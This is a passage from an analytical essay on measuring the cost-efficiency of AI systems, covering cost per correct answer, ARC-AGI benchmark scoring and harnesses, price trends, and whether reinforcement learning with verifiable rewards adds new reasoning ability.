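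The cheap system can also cost much more than its average. About one time in 20, it would need more than 58 attempts, which would cost over $60 with the checks included.

If a system can never solve a problem, its cost per correct answer on that problem is infinite. Dividing the bill for a whole benchmark by the number of correct answers can hide this. Suppose a system charges $1 per attempt, always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Its average cost is $2 per correct answer, but no amount of spending would solve the other half. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of a correct answer separately for each problem, using either the model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper, and then average over the problems. Including the expert keeps every figure finite.

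On this measure, the best choice depends heavily on the task. Adding two-digit numbers cost $0.000048 per problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and about 400 times as much with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and the expert, and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini and the expert. These averages are somewhat optimistic because they assume the buyer knows in advance which problems to send straight to the expert, while a real buyer would pay for some failed attempts first.

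Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting and self-refinement rarely raised accuracy enough to justify their cost. Mirzaei's figures for the largest model on MATH-500 show why. A single attempt used 536 tokens and was right 67.9% of the time, or about 790 tokens per correct answer. A vote among 16 attempts was right 74.4% of the time but needed about 11,500 tokens per correct answer. However, C/R assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and stop, which makes a vote unnecessary. A user who can't do that may still find it worthwhile to use 16 times as many tokens to be wrong less often.

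### Choosing a unit

Equal cost can mean equal tokens, arithmetic operations, dollars, time or energy, and how efficient a system looks can depend on which of these is measured.

| Unit | Most useful for | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Comparing methods that use the same model | Model size, and text the model reads if only its output counts |
| Arithmetic operations | Comparing models of known size | How efficiently the hardware runs them |
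| Dollars | Deciding what to buy | Whether a change comes from the technology or the seller's pricing |
| Wall-clock time | Work with a deadline | How many chips run in parallel |
| Energy | Estimating electricity use | Whether savings come from the model or from newer chips |

Comparing systems by token count ignores the size of the model. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. Its output tokens cost $75 per million, compared with $10 for GPT-5. Counting only the tokens a model writes also favours methods that reread a lot of text. When Mirzaei's models picked the best of eight solutions, they read up to 1.42 tokens for each token they wrote, compared with at most 0.37 for voting. When Mirzaei counted both the tokens read and the tokens written, picking's largest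 loss to voting grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

Token budgets are not always public. The leaderboard team ran Anthropic's models at high effort with 4,096 reasoning tokens, but OpenAI does not disclose the token budgets for its effort settings.

Counting arithmetic operations accounts for model size, but an outsider can't do it for a model whose size is secret. The count can also mislead a buyer. Kapoor and colleagues describe a chart in which Mistral compared models by active parameters, the ones used to compute each token. Its Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same to run as Meta's Llama 2 13B by that measure, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral.

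Dollar cost is what matters to a buyer, but it is an awkward measure for researchers because a score that depends on price can change overnight even if the model hasn't. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues recommend separate evaluations for buyers and researchers, and ask evaluators to publish token counts alongside dollar costs so that anyone can recalculate the costs at current prices.

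Running time depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Sixteen independent attempts can run together and finish almost as quickly as one, but each round of Self-Refine can start only after the previous one ends. Mirzaei's case for voting would therefore be even stronger if systems were compared by running time, provided the user has enough hardware. Published times can also be unreliable. The leaderboard team ran so many evaluations in parallel that providers' rate limits may have slowed some of them.

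All five units normally leave out the cost of training. A developer can often pay once to make every later answer cheaper. In a small-scale test of this, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $2.70 searching for a better prompt for GPT-3.5 on a question-answering task. The new prompt cut the cost of 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17 at similar accuracy, so the search paid for itself after roughly 1,300 questions. Training a model involves the same trade with far larger sums. A model may answer in one short attempt because of a very large search during training, and no measure of cost per answer will show that search.

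### How quickly costs change

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It used scores and token counts from the research group Epoch AI and archived prices from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Among models that offered the best accuracy for their price, the cost of reaching the same score fell by a factor of about 5 per year on GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, and about 12 on practice questions for the AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5, but the data were too sparse to establish that the price fell at all. A factor of about 3 per year seems to come from better algorithms, and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

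Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress in scores came from higher spending. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond rose about half as fast when the researchers held price constant, which suggests that roughly half of the apparent progress came from higher spending. But controlling for price made no difference among the seven models that set a new record on the benchmark. On the other two benchmarks, progress depended much less on higher spending.

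Dollar comparisons soon go out of date when prices change this fast. The two systems in the earlier example cost $1.00 and $1.67 per correct answer. If only the more expensive system's price fell fivefold, its correct answers would cost 33 cents each, and it would be the better choice even if checking answers were free.

### A standard compute report

A reader can convert between units only if the evaluator has published the ingredients. Wei and colleagues propose a standard report with four entries: the compute that the model uses to write candidate answers, the compute that any scoring model uses to judge them, the compute for verification such as running tests, and the wall-clock time. They approximate the total number of arithmetic operations as

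C_total ≈ 2 × P_policy × T_policy + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + C_verify

Here P_policy is the number of parameters in the model that writes the answers, and T_policy is the number of tokens it processes. P_eval and T_eval are the same quantities for the scoring model, and C_verify is the compute used for verification. The factor of 2 reflects the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter typically takes part in per token.

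The formula can reveal compute that a token count would miss. In one of the baselines that Bilal and colleagues tested, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote eight solutions and a scoring model with 32 billion chose among them. Suppose each solution has 1,000 tokens. Writing all eight takes 2 × 1.5 billion × 8,000, or 24 trillion operations. Reading them takes the scoring model 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion, which is more than 95% of the total. If we counted only the tokens in the solutions, this system would appear to use the same compute as a simple vote among eight. The usual advice in the studies that Wei and colleagues survey is to use only 20–30% of the compute for evaluation.

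Wei and colleagues want researchers to report performance as a function of these costs, for example as tokens per solved problem, alongside ordinary accuracy. They intend the report to describe costs, not to rank methods. The formula is only a first approximation, and outsiders can't fill in the parameter counts of most commercial models. The report also omits training compute and people's time, although an hour of expert checking may cost more than everything it includes.

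### Expensive first demonstrations

The main objection to cost control is that it could hide the first demonstration of something new, because early successes are often very expensive. For instance, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A leaderboard with a limit of $10 per task would have excluded that run, and a ranking by cost per correct answer could have placed it below much weaker systems.

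This is a good reason not to rely on a low spending limit or a single ranking, but not to leave out cost. A Pareto frontier always includes the highest accuracy anyone has reached, whatever it cost, so a record-breaking run stays on the frontier until another system matches it for less. That may not take long, since a $3,000 answer will cost between $3 and $24 after three years if the price of a given score keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

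Comparing systems at equal cost can strengthen the claim that a demonstration is new. If an older system still fails when given the same budget for retries, the new system has done something that retrying could not, but if the older system reaches the same score, only the budget was new. A fair comparison at $3,000 per task would cost $300,000 for 100 tasks, far more than most independent researchers can spend. The developer has already spent that much once, and could at least run the older system on a few randomly chosen tasks at $3,000 each.

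## Making efficiency part of the score

A leaderboard that lists cost next to accuracy leaves readers to decide how much each matters. The ARC-AGI benchmarks go further, because their designer, François Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

Chollet set out this definition in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence in this sense, because a developer can make a system very skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice data. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

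The definition penalizes a system mainly for the prior knowledge and experience it needs, which are separate from the compute it uses. A system that learned the game in ten rounds but spent a month calculating between them would still have learned from very little experience.

Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

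At first, the only test of efficiency was the small number of examples. A solved task earned the same credit however much computation it took, so heavy search could score well. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations on grids.

### o3 at two levels of compute

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 private tasks. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had the best score of any earlier GPT model, at 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), only the 75.7% score earned a place on the public leaderboard, which had a spending limit of $10,000.

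Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so almost all the extra compute went into making more attempts. Each doubling of compute added about 1.6 percentage points.

The cost of the runs is much harder to determine. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use a substitute. The six-attempt run qualified for the leaderboard, so the first estimate must have been below $100 per task. ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, in March 2025, and to that of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. For the private tasks, its table now gives only the latest estimates. But one row, for a run on 400 public tasks, still lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, which appears to be the March rate. The table below applies both rates to the private tasks.

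| Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 attempts | Cost per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| About $600 (from March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 |
| $80 (from December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

At the March rate, the run that had qualified would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit, although o3 had done the same work and used the same number of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give another estimate, about $3,000 per task for the larger run. A spending limit in dollars is easy to understand, but whether o3 had met this one depended on which other product's prices ARC Prize used.

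The larger run is expensive at any of these prices. At the latest rate, its extra 12 percentage points cost about $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional task solved.

### Was it brute force?

Chollet denied that o3 had succeeded by brute force. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote in the ARC Prize post. Years of scaling up language models had raised the score only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

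The history only partly supports this, because most of it concerns training compute. The post doesn't report how an older model would perform with o3's budget per task.

In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and answers a question by fetching one and applying it. This fails on a new kind of puzzle, which needs a new combination of programs. He suggested that o3 looked for such combinations by searching through possible chains of reasoning, each a sort of program in plain English, with another model presumably judging which were promising. He admitted that this was speculation. If he was right, o3 did search heavily, but what it had learned in training guided the search.

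The scores fit this account. A grid of 900 cells in ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways, so six random guesses would almost certainly fail. A fairer comparison is with a program that searches through possible rules instead of possible grids. Chollet put the best results from basic enumeration of this kind at up to 50%, well above any GPT model of the time but well below o3 with six attempts. Still, o3 could do a lot of trial and error within a 56,000-token attempt, so it may have searched more than "six attempts" suggests.

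Practice is a more serious complication. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. By Chollet's definition, a system that has practised on similar puzzles deserves less credit for solving new ones.

The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said it was a different model, with less compute available per question and no direct training on the puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the lack of training on the puzzles. At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, and it consistently used more tokens than at medium effort on the tasks it solved at both levels.

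### The same puzzles for 17 cents

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.17 per task, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It was more accurate than o3's larger run and about 27,000 times cheaper. At the fastest rate of decline that Gundlach and colleagues found, twelvefold per year, the price of a given score would have fallen by a factor of only about 120 in the 23 months between the two runs.

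The comparison overstates the progress, however, because it starts from a run in which a lot of money went toward the last few points. Compared with o3's six-attempt run, the cost fell by a factor of about 160, which is much closer to the usual pace.

Results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from March 2025, followed the same pattern. People take about five minutes per task, and the released version of o3 scored below 3%. The best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited compute, reached 24% at $0.20 per task. A year later, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, scored 85.8% at $0.13 per task.

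ARC Prize suspects that training explains some of this. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The model then needs much less search during the test. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The benchmark's files store colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning matched colours to the right numbers even though the prompt hadn't explained the code or named the benchmark. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC data, but not how much that raised its score or whether Google was trying to raise it. If ARC Prize is right, part of the search behind the 17-cent answers took place during training.

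### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game compared with people. ARC Prize considered also counting data, time, compute and risk against a system, but chose moves as a single stand-in for all of them. A system that blindly tries everything uses more moves than one that soon understands the game. Moves, unlike tokens, can also be counted for both people and machines.

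The designers tried to make sure that random play would fail anyway. They decided that random moves should not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries, and that a million steps of random play should not win any level after the first. They were less strict about the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In one game, random play wins it about once in 355 tries.

For each level that a system finishes, the score compares its number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h:

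level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, h/a is 0.5 and the level score is 25%. If it takes 100 moves, the score is 1%. Without squaring, the scores would be 50% and 10%, which ARC Prize considered too high for inefficient play.

The second example can't occur in an official run. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system on any level once it has used five times the human baseline, so the lowest score for a finished level is about 4%. That minimum limits how many levels a model with a very low score can have finished, which critics at launch said the squared penalty hid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% at launch, so it can have finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by how much each one counts. With so few levels finished, its result would have looked poor under a gentler formula too.

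Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and the game's score is the weighted average of the level scores. The last level is therefore worth 5/15, or a third of the game, while the first, a tutorial, is worth 1/15. A system that stops early can't make up for it by playing the earlier levels well, because its score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. If it finishes only the first three of five levels, it can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

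The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from distorting the result, but the paper describes the cap inconsistently. The text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, while the formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which makes the maximum 1.15², or 132%. If a system finishes the first four levels in half the baseline number of moves but is slower than the baseline on the fifth, with h/a = 0.8, it scores 64% on that last level. With a maximum of 115% per level, its score for the game is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.64)/15, or 98%. With a maximum of 132%, the average exceeds 100%, and the limit for the game reduces it to 100%. The difference is only two points, but it matters when leading models score close to 100%.

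The choice of baseline has mattered more. Critics at the launch quoted a definition based on the second-best first-time player. The April paper ranks everyone who finished a level by how many moves they took and uses the "upper median", for instance the third of four or five finishers. By September, ARC Prize was describing the baseline as the median among players who finished. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30 moves, and a system takes 20. The system scores 25% against the second-best player and 49% against the median player.

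All three versions leave out the people who gave up. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. On a hard level, the baseline may therefore come from only two or three unusually good players, which would make it demanding and unreliable.

### Thinking costs nothing

ARC Prize counts only commands that change the game, not reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the system. A system may consider a million plans before it acts, and the benchmark still records one action. By the same rule, each of Deep Blue's chess moves would have counted as one action, even though the computer searched billions of positions to choose it.

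ARC Prize has seen models use this freedom. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, in a research harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. Astra built its own search programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra could then test a plan in its copy of the game before using a real move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the human testers had no such tools, and treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

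Searching a copy of the game is only partly a loophole, because it works only if the copy is right, and the player has to infer the rules from a few moves in the real game. Plans based on a wrong model of the guards would fail. Action efficiency therefore measures how much a system learns from each observation, which more thinking cannot simply replace. This is close to what Chollet meant in 2019. People also think between moves, and ARC Prize doesn't count that thinking against them either.

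The claim that the number of moves can stand in for compute is much weaker. Two systems that both finish a level in 12 moves get the same score, even if one used a thousand times as many tokens. ARC Prize therefore plots the cost of each run beside its score. As with ARC-AGI-1, compute is reported alongside the score but isn't part of it.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize used two harnesses to run GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games it uses to test commercial models. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long sessions.

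| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

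In the adapter, every step down in effort raised the cost. In the standard harness, the medium setting cost nearly twice as much as max and scored 24 points less. The low setting was an exception there, as it was cheaper than medium, but it did worse than no reasoning at all. Lower effort probably raised costs because a model that thinks less before each move makes more moves, and it has to reread its notes and the screen each time.

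The benchmark measures efficiency mainly by counting moves. At max effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI that could solve a game would still need many more moves than a person. It found instead that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and then use about as many moves as people do. If so, the squared penalty matters less than its designers expected. It still lowers the scores of brute-force systems, but a plain count of finished levels might rank the leading models similarly.

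The two best scores used the same model, so the 37-point gap between them comes from the harness. OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed sessions. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from The Decoder, explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same standard conditions for everyone. Chollet would accept a provider's settings if they were general and the results stated both the settings and the cost.

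His condition about generality matters because a harness can also contain the answer. In one early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The researchers had worked out a strategy that suited some games, so they deserve most of the credit for the 97.1%. OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no advice about games, and its customers can use them for any long task. A person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do, while the standard score measures how well it performs when it has to write everything down.

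With the adapter, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time on the games it solved in both harnesses, across all effort levels. Much of the compute in the standard runs apparently went into reconstructing the model's earlier reasoning.

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in the provider adapter for $4,100 and 70.3% in the standard harness for $24,200. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, so its higher score presumably comes from an adapter. If so, the order of Fable 5.2 and Astra depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points in the standard harness, where a model has only its own notes, and Astra leads by about two with adapters, which let each model use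 its maker's tools.

### Compared with whom?

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* justifies its cost axis by saying that true intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. Whether a model or a person is more efficient depends on which resource one counts.

GPT-6 Astra needed far fewer moves than the human testers but cost much more per game. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. That comes to about $17.78 for each finished game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $342 per game, about 19 times as much. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $75 per game, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 98.2% for $1,500 in total, cost $27 per game.

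These figures understate the cost of using people, because many players didn't finish and a buyer who wants a finished game also has to pay for the failed attempts. If six in ten players finish, each finished game costs $12.78/0.6 plus the $5 bonus, or about $26, almost the same as Sol. If only two in ten finish, it costs about $69, and Sol is much cheaper. But the fee mostly paid people to travel to a test centre and give up an afternoon, so someone playing at home might do it for less.

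ARC Prize's third comparison uses the brain's energy consumption. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents for each game a person tried. Sol's $27 is about 40,000 times as much. ARC Prize calls energy the closer comparison with AI, but Sol's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, while the brain's figure covers only power. If electricity made up only 1% of Sol's price, a percentage chosen purely for illustration, the model would still have used about 400 times as much energy as the brain. A real comparison would need the chips' electricity use.

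On ARC-AGI-1, whether a model looks efficient depends on which human cost it is compared with. In 2024, ARC Prize estimated that a person would solve its tasks for about $5 each. o3's cheaper run cost more than that, at $27 per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra, at $0.17, costs about a thirtieth as much as a person. But the energy a brain uses in 30 seconds costs roughly 0.003 cents, and by that standard the model is some 5,000 times as expensive.

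An employer choosing between a model and a person for a job would compare the model's price with wages. An engineer who wants to know how far computers are from the brain's efficiency would do better to measure energy. The number of moves matters most when each move uses up something outside the computer. A chemist whose experiments take a week and cost $10,000 each would pay $342 for extra computation if it saved a single experiment.

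## Does training add ability or only make search cheaper?

Suppose a language model solves a problem about once in 300 attempts, then solves it on the first try after further training. Either training gave the model an ability it lacked, or the model could already solve the problem and training only made the search unnecessary. The difference matters to developers because a method that only makes existing solutions easier to find will eventually run out of solutions to work on.

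The dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers start from a base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each training question, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with trained versions of the same models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems. They tested other pairs of models on programming and on problems with pictures. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 1,024.

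The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores over the course of training on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The Omni-MATH scores come from 821 problems that the researchers held back from training.

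| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The curves can cross because training may raise the success rate on some problems and lower it on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0.1%. The average score with one attempt rises from 26% to about 50%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 99.7% to 61%, because the trained model will probably fail all 256 attempts at the harder problem.

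Trained models sometimes outscore the base model even when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained the same base model with six different algorithms, and all six resulting models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model on MATH-500 with 256 attempts per problem. One of them also scored 0.6 points higher on the Omni-MATH test problems.

### The case for "no new ability"

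Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR does not give models new reasoning abilities, and that the base model sets the limit on what the trained one can do. Their argument needs four claims:

1. When a base model gets a right answer within a few hundred attempts, it has usually solved the problem and not just guessed.
2. With that many attempts, base models solve nearly every problem that the trained models solve.
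3. The trained models' solutions are ones that the base models would also write.
4. A model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts already has the ability to solve it.

Experiments can test the claims about guessing, coverage and the solutions, but whether a rare success counts as an ability depends on what we mean by "can solve".

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and the trained model solved 19, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. These totals mean little by themselves, because blind guessing with that many attempts would also solve about 19.

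Yue and colleagues therefore looked for signs of guessing. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right when told to answer without reasoning, and the curves for the other 18 still showed a similar pattern. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, and to five of the six from the AIME that they could judge. The results for programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

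Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before it) are correct. Suppose ten of 1,024 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, but only two of those ten reason correctly. With 100 attempts, the problem's pass@k is 64% and its CoT-Pass@K is 19%.

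One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a trained version called DAPO-Qwen-32B. When the study scored only final answers, it found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. When it also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at up to 1,024 attempts. In one typical failure, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

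The trained model did not show this advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On two easier benchmarks, the trained and base models differed little because the base model soon found correct solutions too.

An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek checked the reasoning in each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand, but give no overall error rate. Requiring a solution to pass all three checks reduces random errors. If the model accepts a flawed solution 10% of the time at random, it will accept it three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if it can't detect a certain kind of mistake, it will probably miss that kind of mistake all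 three times.

The greater risk to Wen and colleagues' conclusion is that the judge was too strict, since a lenient judge would have helped the base model by counting its flawed solutions. The judge's instructions listed missing steps as an error, so it may have rejected base-model solutions that were correct but brief. I think the AIME result is still good evidence that many of the base model's late successes were not real solutions, but it isn't a reason to discount the programming results.

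Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, attempts with sound reasoning will earn more reward on average, so training will make them more common. But this works only if the model sometimes reasons soundly to begin with, so the proof is compatible with the view that RLVR amplifies abilities the model already has.

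### Which problems training gains and loses

Average scores can hide changes in which problems a model solves. In Yue and colleagues' AIME test, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on many more questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some of them. One of the trained models they tested, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through unusually long training designed to keep it exploring. Out of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, both it and its starting model solved 2,388. Only the trained model solved another 48, only the starting model solved another 175, and neither solved the remaining 793.

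Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it will fail to solve that question in 37% of tests with 8,192 attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and every model in the main comparison lost more questions than it gained. The imbalance was small for some of the larger models. A 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4, for instance, gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

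The ratio of losses to gains also makes ProRL look worse than it is. Its starting model solved three times as many questions as it missed, so there were far more questions to lose than to gain. After training, the model missed about 7% of the questions it had solved before and solved about 6% of those it had missed.

Individual tasks show both patterns. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training reduced the number of attempts needed. On another set of these puzzles, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried.

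A model struggles to learn to solve new problems through RLVR because the training relies on successful attempts. If a model makes eight attempts at a training question and all eight fail, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. The model therefore learns least from the questions that could extend its range.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this with a little help from a teacher. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They then trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the boundary of what it could solve, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, locating the boundary again each time.

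Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised the average score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of them. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved. They therefore gained about six problems for each one they lost, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found.

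One reason for caution is that the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods, in which case reinforcement learning only made them reliable. Another is that some of the base models did surprisingly badly. One of them, the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge AIME solutions, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with 256 attempts. A limit on answer length, or some other constraint in the test, may have held it back. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that constraint.

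Training on written solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared RLVR with training on written solutions, using the same base model and the same set of problems, and tested the resulting models on Minerva. With one attempt, the RLVR model scored 41% and the model trained on written solutions scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the RLVR model scored 55%, below both the model trained on written solutions (67%) and the base model (63%). The narrowing therefore comes from how current RLVR works, and other kinds of training can avoid it.

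### Would the base model have written the same solution?

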